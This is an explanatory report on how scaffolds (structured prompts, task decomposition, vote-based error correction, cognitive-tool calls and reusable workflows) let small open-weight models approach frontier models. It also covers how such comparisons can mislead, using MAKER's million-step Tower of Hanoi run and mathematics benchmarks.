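# When structured workflows let small open-weight models match frontier systems

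## What a scaffold is and what counts as matching a frontier model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it works from the text the user typed, and nothing outside it checks the result. For much serious work, people now put the model inside an ordinary computer program that splits up the task, looks things up, runs checks, and asks the model again when a check fails. Engineers call this program a scaffold or a harness. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues define scaffolds as the software and tools that a model interacts with, built to improve how it operates or to give it new abilities. The components they list include terminal access, system prompts, memory management, majority voting and stopping rules.

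A good scaffold might let a modest model match a frontier model, meaning one of the strongest models available at the time, and writing a scaffold costs far less than training a model. Researchers have reported such matches on formal tasks such as proofs, programs and puzzles, where exact rules determine whether an answer is correct. The significance of these results depends largely on what the scaffold contributed and how the frontier model was tested.

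### Open weights and size

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights and run the model on their own machines. With a proprietary model, users send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

Openness is separate from size. "Small" here means up to about 35 billion parameters, but the boundary is a convention, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis sets it at 40 billion on its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is open-weight, so anyone may download it. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put its files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after compression to four bits per parameter, and all but ruled out running it on a single machine with consumer graphics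 cards.

Many current models also have two sizes, because they use a mixture-of-experts design that sends each token through only a few of the network's many alternative blocks. The total parameter count largely determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count, the number of parameters used to process one token, largely determines how much computation each token requires. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, activates under 3 billion of its 15 billion, so it needs the memory of a 15-billion-parameter model but does roughly the arithmetic of a 3-billion-parameter one.

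### The five parts of a scaffold

Suppose someone simply asks a weak model to list every three-digit number that is divisible by 7 and whose digits add up to 10. There are eight (154, 217, 280, 343, 406, 532, 721 and 910). The model lists five of them and one wrong number.

The remedy that requires the fewest resources is a structured prompt, which sets out the reasoning steps. Here it might instruct the model to call the digits *a*, *b* and *c*, write both conditions as equations, solve them, and only then list numbers. Some structured prompts assign roles instead, so that the model solves the problem in one call and criticises the solution in another.

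Decomposition goes further by splitting the task into parts. The scaffold sends the model nine short questions, one for each leading digit, and joins the answers itself. Each question is easier than the whole task, and the model cannot lose track of which digit it is on, because the scaffold handles the sequence.

Retrieval means looking up relevant text and adding it to what the model sees. A reference collection might contain the fact that 100*a* + 10*b* + *c* leaves the same remainder on division by 7 as 2*a* + 3*b* + *c*, since 100 is 98 + 2 and 10 is 7 + 3. If the leading digit is 2, the required digit sum of 10 gives *c* = 8 − *b*, and the expression becomes 12 + 2*b*. This is a multiple of 7 only when *b* is 1 or 8, which gives 217 and 280.

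The scaffold then verifies the answers with a few lines of code that divide each proposed number by 7 and add up its digits. No number with leading digit 6 qualifies, but a model may well propose one anyway, such as 623. That is 7 × 89, but its digits add up to 11, so the code rejects it and the scaffold returns it to the model with the reason. The code checks only the numbers on the list, so it cannot detect a missing one. If the model finds 217 but overlooks 280, everything it submits passes.

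The last part is sampling with selection. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so twenty runs of the nine questions will give somewhat different lists. The scaffold can keep the most common list, but it does better to pool every number that passed the check in any run, which recovers the missing 280 as long as one run found it. Pooling works here because the answer is a list of items that can be checked separately. Most problems require a single answer, so the scaffold has to choose one.

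Real scaffolds combine these parts freely, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to separate the contributions, but their data was not detailed enough.

### Elicitation and supplied ability

The verifier in the example already tests for both conditions. One more line of code would make it try all 900 three-digit numbers and print the eight that qualify. A scaffold with that line would score 100% with any model or with none, so the model should get no credit for the score.

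That is the extreme case of a scaffold supplying the ability. The other extreme is elicitation, which means getting a model to show ability it already has, without changing its parameters. An instruction to write down the equations first contains no mathematics about sevens, so if the model then succeeds, it already had the ability and the plain question did not bring it out. Repeated sampling also mostly elicits existing ability.

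A scaffold can supply ability in three ways. Code can do the computing, as in the loop over 900 numbers. Looked-up facts can provide a step that the model would not have found, as the remainder rule may have done. The scaffold can also contain a stronger model's work. If a frontier model wrote the nine sub-questions, or a few worked examples for the prompt, then part of the result is due to that model even though it was not used in the test.

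The line between the scaffold's contribution and the model's is sometimes unclear. A scaffold may give the model a fact it could have worked out, such as that the digits of 623 add up to 11. If the scaffold provides a Python interpreter and the model writes a loop over 900 numbers, the model comes up with the idea and the interpreter does the arithmetic. Splitting a problem into parts shows some skill if the model does it unaided, but if a researcher splits it by hand, part of the job has been done for the model.

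Two experiments help distinguish these cases. The first puts a weaker model into the same scaffold. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold probably produced the result. The second changes the task, for example to finding four-digit numbers divisible by 13. Elicited ability should carry over fairly well, but the rule about remainders on division by 7 no longer helps. The distinction doesn't matter to a user who only wants the eight numbers, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses the score to infer what the model could do on other tasks.

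### What repeated attempts can buy: pass@k

Sampling can make a weak model look strong very quickly, and the arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct. If *k* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has *p* = 0.05. Ten attempts raise its chance of at least one success to about 0.40. With fifty attempts, the chance that every one fails is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so pass@50 is about 0.92.

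The formula applies only to repeated attempts at a single problem, where no attempt builds on an earlier one. It is badly misleading when applied to an average success rate over many problems. Suppose a model averages 5% on single attempts at a test of 100 problems. If *p* = 0.05 for every problem, fifty attempts at each will solve about 92 of them. If the model instead always solves five of the problems and never solves the other 95, it will solve only five, however many attempts it makes.

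A person or program must still pick out a correct answer. At *p* = 0.05, fifty attempts produce on average two or three correct answers and more than forty-five wrong ones. If a proof checker can tell them apart, the whole system scores close to pass@50. Without such a checker, pass@50 is only an upper limit, and selection errors lower the actual score.

The frontier model's score in these comparisons is usually pass@1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* generally counts a model's first attempt and averages over repeats where a test has them. A small model's pass@50 isn't directly comparable with such a score, because it counts a problem as solved if any of fifty attempts succeeds.

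### The four-way comparison

Suppose a small model solves 30 of 100 problems without a scaffold and 70 with one, while a frontier model solves 70 without one. Claims that a small model has matched a frontier model usually compare the small model with a scaffold to the frontier model without one. They leave out how well the frontier model does with the same scaffold.

That fourth number changes how to interpret the other three. If the frontier model solves 72 with the scaffold, the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 2. If it solves 95, the scaffold helped both models and the gap is still 25 points. Anyone who can run the small model in the scaffold can usually run the large one in it too. A four-way comparison therefore measures the weaker and the stronger model, each with and without the same scaffold. The test also needs problems hard enough that both models fail some. If both reach 99 with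 the scaffold, one could still be much better than the other on harder problems.

Leaving out the fourth number is defensible for a purchasing decision, where price per solved task may matter more than which model would do better on equal terms, but much less defensible for a claim about ability.

A reader can't guess the missing number either, because a change of scaffold can help every model or help some and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds. On GAIA, a test of questions for a general assistant, switching from the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold to one called Open Deep Research improved some models and hurt others, and any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their relative order. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that has models debug their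 own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. All 18 models in the data were frontier models of various release dates, however, so the study doesn't show how small models would respond.

"Bare" also needs a definition. One test on the Artificial Analysis index consists of simulated office projects, which the company runs in its own harness, with a tool for executing code and up to 500 turns per task. A leaderboard score can therefore involve a scaffold even when none is mentioned. The choice of baseline matters a lot. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of their scaffolds would have looked far more impressive compared with a baseline without tools.

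### The gap in December 2026

A scaffold has to close two gaps, one between open-weight and proprietary models and one between small and frontier models.

For the first, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. The scores come from the Progress Index, which is estimated with item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page. This method from educational testing estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, so that models from different years can share one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177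 days behind.

So the best open-weight model trails by about three months. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. It is based only on public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

Three months is at the short end of the usual range. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis, gives a lag of roughly three to nine months since mid-2023. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which a proprietary laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, the others work out how, and catching up takes about half as long as it did the time before. The two accounts are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match one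 fixed model, the first of its era, while the frontier keeps moving.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is enormous, so none of this describes small models. For those, the better guide is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (December 2026) gives MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B a score of 11, the highest among open-weight models that activate fewer than 4 billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. More active parameters do not guarantee a higher score. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B activates about eleven times as many as MiniCPM5 but scores 6.

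These scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the index, because the company keeps replacing tests. The 65 comes from version 5.0.1. The December 2 article on MiniCPM5 doesn't give a version, but Raschka was already recording version 5.0 scores on November 1, so the 11 is almost certainly a version 5 score too.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's best-known score is the 55 it got in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page attributes that score to version 4.3.2 of its index, which had ten tests, several of them since dropped or replaced by harder ones. The 55 should be compared with the scores that *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) listed at the time: 53 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. It should not be subtracted from Fable 5.2's 65, because the two scores come from different sets of tests.

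Small models also scored closer to the top on the older versions. On August 17, Willison (2026) reported a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model. Eleven days earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had launched version 4.1.1 with Claude Opus 5 in the lead at 63. That is a gap of 11 points, compared with a gap of 54 points for MiniCPM5 in December. Both the models and the tests differ, so the comparison isn't evidence that small models lost ground, but it does show that a single figure for "the gap" isn't very informative.

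On some formal tasks, a small model can score so close to the maximum that a frontier model has little room to do better. The Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *奥数双金牌级推理落地，端侧AI成本曲线再下探* (2026) that MiniCPM5, the same model that scores 11 on the general index, took 123 of 126 points in the AI test at the final of the 2026 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad. A frontier model could have beaten it by three points at most. The article does not mention whether MiniCPM5 used a scaffold, so this result cannot yet be placed in a four-way comparison.

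## Splitting a long task into single steps, and why outside bookkeeping adds power

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

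In 2025, researchers at Apple used the puzzle to test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models did well on small stacks but failed abruptly on larger ones. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that the models were reliable only up to five or six disks. Cognizant (2025), the company where most of that team works, says that models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks.

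Small errors that compound over many moves could explain this result, even though eight disks take only 255 moves. A model that gets each move right 999 times in 1,000 has a 94% chance of finishing six disks, a 36% chance of finishing ten and no realistic chance of finishing twenty. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test of this explanation. The models received an explicit rule for the puzzle, with shuffled disk labels to rule out memorised solutions, and had to list the first *c* moves for ten disks. Their failures fit a curve for small random errors that accumulate, which counts against a sudden collapse of reasoning. If small errors are the cause, a program that catches them at each step should let a model complete many more steps.

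### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues built such a program, MAKER, and used it to solve the 20-disk puzzle without error. MAKER used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap proprietary model without a reasoning mode. OpenAI has not published the model's size.

MAKER makes a new model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position as three lists of disks, and a strategy. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With two disks, this moves the smaller one to the middle peg, the larger one to the third peg, and then the smaller one on top of the larger one. The strategy works for any even number of disks.

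The model replies with its move and the new position, and the program copies that position into the next prompt. The program doesn't compute the position itself, so an error in either the move or the position can ruin the run. But each call needs only a short prompt. A model that writes all the moves in one reply has to work from the record of its own output, and models tend to become less reliable as that record gets longer.

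### Voting until one answer leads by *k*

Any of the million separate calls can still fail, so MAKER samples several replies to each question and accepts the first answer to get *k* votes ahead of every other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

To see how much this helps, suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Having only one rival is the worst case, because wrong votes do less harm when they are split. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. It has some number *n* of wrong votes and *n* + *k* right ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence is more probable than the second by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *n* is. The odds in favour of the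 right answer are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1, and

chance that the wrong answer wins = 1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

At *p* = 0.99, requiring one more vote of lead makes the odds in favor of the right answer 99 times higher. With *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. The puzzle has slightly more steps than that, so the whole run succeeds only about 34% of the time. With *k* = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the run succeeds 99% of the time.

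That improvement takes only about a third more votes, because a step needs about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average and the required lead *k* rises from three to four. A lead of five would be enough for a run roughly a hundred times as long. In general, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting on longer stretches is much less efficient. At *p* = 0.99, a reply containing 1,000 moves is entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would take a very long time to collect matching correct replies. Under the cost formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive, blocks of 1,000 moves multiply the cost by about 23,000 for the same *k*. Savings this large are possible only when the task can be split finely enough.

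### When the votes are wrong together

The arithmetic assumes that votes are independent and that *p* is the same at every step. If the model gets a particular step wrong 60% of the time, more voting lowers the chance that the right answer wins, from 23% with *k* = 3 to 2% with *k* = 10. One such step in a million would probably make the run fail, while barely changing the model's average accuracy.

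Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence that no such steps exist, though, since a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a handful among a million.

MAKER's main protection is to discard suspicious replies and ask again. It rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens, breaks the required format, or fails to list each of the twenty disks exactly once. An earlier version repaired formatting mistakes instead, but a garbled reply often means that the reasoning had already gone wrong, so repairing it could let a wrong answer count as a vote.

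In the full run, about 1 in 1,000 replies of up to about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 longer replies. Long replies were rare, so rejecting them barely changed the average error rate, but it did more to reduce repeated errors on the same step. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole run. The count was much higher when the program accepted long replies and repaired bad ones, and stricter rejection reduced it.

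One step, number 10,241, still took 18 votes. The right move was to move disk 2 from the third peg onto disk 13. Each peg's list runs from bottom to top, but in the published samples of the two wrong answers, the model read the third peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The two samples have the same wrong move but different versions of the resulting position, so the program counted them as separate answers, which split the votes for that move.

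Both of those positions have a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER's format check doesn't test whether a position is legal, though a few more lines of code would have rejected them. So the experiment shows that voting can work without a verifier that checks the rules, which is useful for tasks where nobody can write one. Meyerson and colleagues didn't need to here, but for such tasks they suggest rewording the prompt between votes or mixing different models, so that one odd prompt doesn't produce the same error every time.

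### Which models could do it, and at what price

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single step wrong. From these error rates they projected the lead and the cost needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run. The measurements come from the earlier version of the program, which repaired malformed replies.

| Model | Weights and parameters | Error rate per step | Lead *k* | Projected cost |
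|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | proprietary, size unpublished | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | proprietary, size unpublished | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | open-weight, 20 billion (small) | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | open-weight, 1 trillion (large) | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open-weight, 671 billion (large) | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | proprietary, size unpublished | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
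| Qwen3 | open-weight, 235 billion (large) | 23.42% | 15 | $11,500 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | proprietary, size unpublished | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | open-weight, 3.2 billion (small) | 100% | none | none |

Model size doesn't reliably predict these error rates. The small gpt-oss-20B made fewer errors than any of the three large open-weight models, and its low price more than offset the cost of the extra votes it needed. Llama 3.2 3B never gave a right answer, and voting cannot help a model that is always wrong. Splitting the task lowers the ability each step requires, but a model still needs some minimum ability.

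The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B therefore had the lowest projected cost. Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B. The successful run is thus evidence about a cheap proprietary model. Success with gpt-oss-20B is only a projection, which assumes that there are no steps the model usually gets wrong.

The reasoning models in the Apple test ran without the scaffold, so GPT-4.1 mini's result also does not show that it has overtaken them. With enough votes, any model that is right more than half the time on every step should manage a perfect run. A stronger model can therefore save money or time inside MAKER, but it cannot score higher.

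### What the experimenters supplied

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, coming up with a plan, from execution, carrying it out. Their main experiment tests only execution. They chose the steps and wrote the strategy into every prompt, so the model only had to apply a two-part rule and update three lists. However, this is the strategy models most often suggest when the prompt doesn't include one.

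An ordinary program can also print the whole solution without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they wanted to test reliability over very long tasks, which is convenient to do with a puzzle whose answers are known. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a user who just wants the puzzle solved should have a model write the program. Brooker (2025) makes much the same point in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*. He asked Kiro, an AI coding tool, to build a Tower of Hanoi game, and argues that what matters most is whether systems containing language models can play such games. By his account, they have been able to for several generations of models.

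In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model supply part of the plan. They gave GPT-4.1 mini multiplication problems and had it split each one into two simpler problems, then split those again, up to a fixed depth. Further calls voted on the proposed splits and on the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a more interesting use of the method, although multiplication has a textbook procedure that breaks into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way, or have splits that are too hard to find.

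### A program that remembers where it has been

Voting repairs mistakes, but even a model that never made mistakes can gain from being called step by step. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove this, assuming a standard conjecture, in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*.

Their example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a set of one-way connections between points contains a route from a starting point to a target. Suppose the model can answer only whether one given point connects directly to another. The connections are A→C, C→D, D→B and E→B, and the question is whether A leads to B. The program asks the model about connections from A to each of the other four points and finds C. It adds C to its list of visited points, asks about connections from C to the three points it has not reached, and finds D. Two more questions, about connections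 from D, find B. The model has then answered nine questions, none of which required it to work out a route.

This is breadth-first search, a standard algorithm. For *N* points it needs at most *N*² questions, and memory proportional to *N* for the lists.

Most language models are transformers, networks that put their input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. A model that has to answer the whole question in one pass is limited to those layers. Complexity theorists study such limits using circuits made of simple gates, and sort problems into classes according to the circuits or machines that can solve them.

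- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates. ("Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length.) Looking up one connection in a table is in AC⁰.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that count, for instance by testing whether most of their inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, TC⁰ circuits can do anything that a fixed-depth transformer can do in one pass.
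- NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with only enough memory for a few positions in its input, if it may also make lucky guesses. Reachability is in NL because such a machine can guess a route one point at a time and remember only where it is and how many steps it has taken.

Reachability is also among the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that a very simple translation turns any other NL problem into a reachability question. If TC⁰ circuits could solve reachability, they could therefore solve everything in NL. The conjecture, which most complexity theorists believe, is that they cannot. The AI-generated proofs listed on November 25 in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) answer several famous questions in complexity theory, but not this one.

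A short chain of thought does not remove this limit. Suppose the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With two possible symbols and an input of about a million characters, a chain of 20 symbols has about a million possible versions. A circuit can check in parallel whether any of them is a valid chain ending in "yes". This adds only two layers, so the problem would still have to be in TC⁰. The same argument works for any fixed set of symbols and any fixed multiple of the logarithm.

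The theorem is less relevant to current reasoning models than it may seem, because they often write thousands of tokens, and a long enough chain of thought can hold its own list of visited points. It also concerns all inputs, however large, so it does not rule out a particular model solving every graph of a particular size.

The scaffold here contributes nearly everything, since the program would work exactly as before if a lookup table replaced the model. By the standard used earlier for the loop over 900 numbers, the search ability belongs to the program. Gai and colleagues have shown that a system can solve problems its model could not solve in a single short answer, even when each call is trivial. MAKER is a simpler case of outside bookkeeping, because the strategy fixes the next move and the program only has to carry one position forward.

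### Training the benefit into the model

Gai and colleagues tried to build a scaffold's help into the model through distillation, which would save the extra calls. They recorded the work of a "teacher", the model combined with its scaffold, and trained a "student" model to write out the whole record by itself in one pass.

The first experiments used tiny transformers of about 0.68 million parameters, trained from scratch on two tasks: writing correctly nested strings of 64 brackets, and solving Sokoban puzzles on a five-by-five grid, where the player pushes a box to a target. The scaffolds either backtracked when a partial solution looked unpromising or ran A* search, which keeps a queue of positions and expands the most promising one first.

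Students of the same size stayed below their teachers. Giving them twenty times as many records or training them longer barely helped. On Sokoban, the teacher with A* search solved about 99% of ordinary puzzles and 98% of a set weighted towards longer solutions, while fine-tuned students scored close to the model without a scaffold.

Larger students did better, but the results are less uniform than the headline finding that greater capacity closes the gap. On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking teacher. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as the students grew, but never closed. Students also learned a simpler scaffold more easily. In it, the teacher deleted its last four brackets after a mistake and tried again. The teacher got 99.6% of ordinary strings right, and the best student got 97%. On strings with unfamiliar proportions of brackets, those figures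 fell to 87% and 68%.

Capacity may not fully explain these gaps. Some teachers had help at test time that the students lacked, such as a perfect checker. In one version of backtracking, the scaffold judged a partial solution by having the model complete it and counting the valid results. Gai and colleagues used one completion per judgement when they recorded the training data but 1,000 when they evaluated, so those students learned from a much noisier search than the one they were compared with.

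Their experiment on competition mathematics avoids this problem because its scaffold has no checker. It used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with its thinking mode switched off. Some calls solve the problem independently, others each write a new solution from several earlier ones, and a last call gives the final answer. The model alone solved about 31% of 500 test problems, and the scaffold raised this to 43.6% with 85 calls per problem. Student models of the same size levelled off near 36% in one pass, so training kept a bit less than half of the gain. Training more of the student's parameters added only 2.2 points.

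A student with 4 billion parameters, also small by the definition used here, outperformed the teacher. Gai and colleagues take this as evidence that absorbing a scaffold needs a larger model. The result is suggestive, but a 4-billion-parameter model may well be better at mathematics before any such training, which could explain some or all of the result. Comparing the 4B student with the same model without the training would settle this. Switching on the thinking mode would be another useful test, since the theory implies that a longer chain of thought should narrow the gap.

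For a model that is already strong for its size, the records may be too long to train on. Gai and colleagues put the same kind of scaffold around QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs. Scaffolds of five to seven calls gave no clear improvement. One with 40 calls did, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the 262,000 the model can take in at once.

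## Structured prompts and reusable workflow skeletons on mathematics problems

MAKER depended on a strategy that its designers already knew and could write into every prompt. Competition mathematics has no such strategy, so a scaffold can include only general advice, such as recalling a similar problem or checking the answer, and the model has to work out how to apply it.

### Four prompts that a model can call

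In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) turned advice of this kind into four "cognitive tools", each of which is a prompt for a separate call to the same model.

- *Understand question* asks for the mathematical concepts involved, the relevant quantities, any useful theorems, and a restatement of the problem as a series of steps.
- *Recall related* asks for two or three similar problems with full solutions. The model writes these from memory, with no database behind it.
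- *Examine answer* asks for a critique of the reasoning so far, including tests such as putting the answer back into the original equations.
- *Backtracking* asks the model to divide its reasoning into steps, find the first bad one, and propose a new route from the last good one.

The main call starts with instructions that list the tools and let the model use them in any order, or not at all. The instructions also offer a $1,000,000 reward for solving the task. When the model writes a tool call, the scaffold pauses the main call and sends the tool's prompt to a fresh call, with whatever inputs the model chose to pass on, such as the question and its current answer. The fresh call doesn't see the rest of the conversation. The main call gets back only the tool's output and then continues.

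A fifth tool writes and runs Python code. The paper mentions it only briefly, but it produces the correct answer in the published example, which asks Llama 3.1 8B for the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. Without tools, the model made a subtraction error, getting 375 instead of 315, and answered 3. With tools, it first called *understand question*, which suggested factorising the numbers. Rather than factorise them, it then called the code tool, which returned 21. *Examine answer* approved the result and reported that four test cases had passed, although nothing in the example shows that they were run. Python did the arithmetic, so the improvement can't be credited to elicitation alone.

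### What the tools added

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. It has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and AMC has 83 from easier contests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first try, first without the tools and then with them.

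| Model | Weights and size | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | open-weight, small | 12.5 → 14.6 | 71.7 → 73.7 | 43.9 → 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open-weight, small | 5.8 → 8.8 | 43.2 → 50.7 | 20.3 → 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | open-weight, small | 17.2 → 32.1 | 74.1 → 81.8 | 52.6 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight, large | 13.1 → 29.8 | 57.0 → 74.7 | 33.0 → 51.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (June 2025 version) | proprietary | 26.7 → 43.3 | – | – |
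| GPT-4.1 (conference version) | proprietary | 32 → 53 | – | – |
| o1-preview, no tools | proprietary | 44.6 | – | – |

The two smallest models gained only two or three points on AIME, which is within the noise, while Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B roughly doubled their scores. This fits the idea that the tools mostly bring out ability a model already has.

Other results make it less clear that the advice itself caused the improvement. On a further set of 50 mathematics questions, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 52.8% to 80.0% with all four tools, but any one of them alone brought it to at least 74.9%, about four-fifths of the full gain. Prompts with such different jobs should differ more in their effects, so the gain may come largely from something the runs had in common, such as the chance to work in several calls, or the code tool if it was available in all of them. The June 2025 version of the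 paper has no run with the code tool alone. The code tool's effect could be large. According to the research lab Megagon, a study accepted for the ACL 2026 conference found that access to tools such as a code interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points, though the models' written reasoning often got worse.

### Tools compared with one long prompt

It is simpler to put all the advice in one prompt. Ebouky and colleagues tested this on the same 50 questions with an existing "cognitive prompt", which makes the model go through eight steps in order, from restating the problem to verifying the solution.

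| Model | No advice | One long prompt | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

The long prompt helped Llama 3.3 70B about half as much as the tools did, but made the two smallest models perform slightly worse. Ebouky and colleagues attribute the difference to modularity. With tools, the model can pick the operation it needs and focus on it in a fresh call, without all the earlier text in its context.

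That explanation is plausible and fits MAKER's results with short, separate prompts, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The long prompt overlaps with the tools but has no instruction to recall similar solved problems or return to an earlier step, and it was tested without the code tool. A fairer test would put the text of all four tools into one prompt and give both versions Python.

### The stronger model gains as well

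With the tools, Llama 3.3 70B closed about half the gap to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 30% to o1-preview's 44%, a difference of more than four problems out of 30, so tianpan.co's *Cognitive Tool Scaffolding* (2026) is too generous in describing the result as "nearly matching" o1-preview.

In June 2025, Ebouky and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1's score rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, just short of o1-preview's. Those percentages correspond to exactly 8 and 13 problems out of 30 and have no error margin, so they may come from a single run. The NeurIPS version of *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* instead gives 32% and 53%, which puts GPT-4.1 ahead of o1-preview.

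GPT-4.1 was also tested with and without the tools. In the June figures, it led Llama 3.3 70B by 13.6 points without them and 13.5 with them. The conference figures for GPT-4.1 differ, and tianpan.co lists them beside the same Llama and Qwen scores. There, the tools increased GPT-4.1's lead from 19 points to 23 over Llama and from 15 to 21 over the small Qwen2.5 32B. The older open-weight models therefore moved closer to o1-preview without tools, but gained no ground on a stronger model that had the same tools. o1-preview was never given the tools, and it was about nine months old by June 2025.

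### Reusing the skeleton of a workflow

Ebouky and colleagues wrote their tools by hand and let the model choose the order. Another approach uses software to search for a good order and fixes it in advance. AFlow, one such system, tries many workflows on a task and keeps the best. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, this search cost $22.50 and took about three hours, and it must be repeated for each new task.

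*Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these searches keep arriving at similar designs. The best workflows for mathematics tend to produce several solutions and compare them, while those for programming tend to write code, run tests and retry after a failure. The paper's system, SWIFT, reuses these skeletons on new tasks.

SWIFT starts from the records of earlier searches. For each task, it takes the best workflow, a poor one that scored less than 60% of the best score, and one that scored zero. A language model compares the three, along with their error logs, and writes design rules and "output contracts". The design rules cover which steps to combine and when. The output contracts specify the exact form of a result, such as "42" rather than "The answer is 42", because a later step or the grading program may fail to read any other form.

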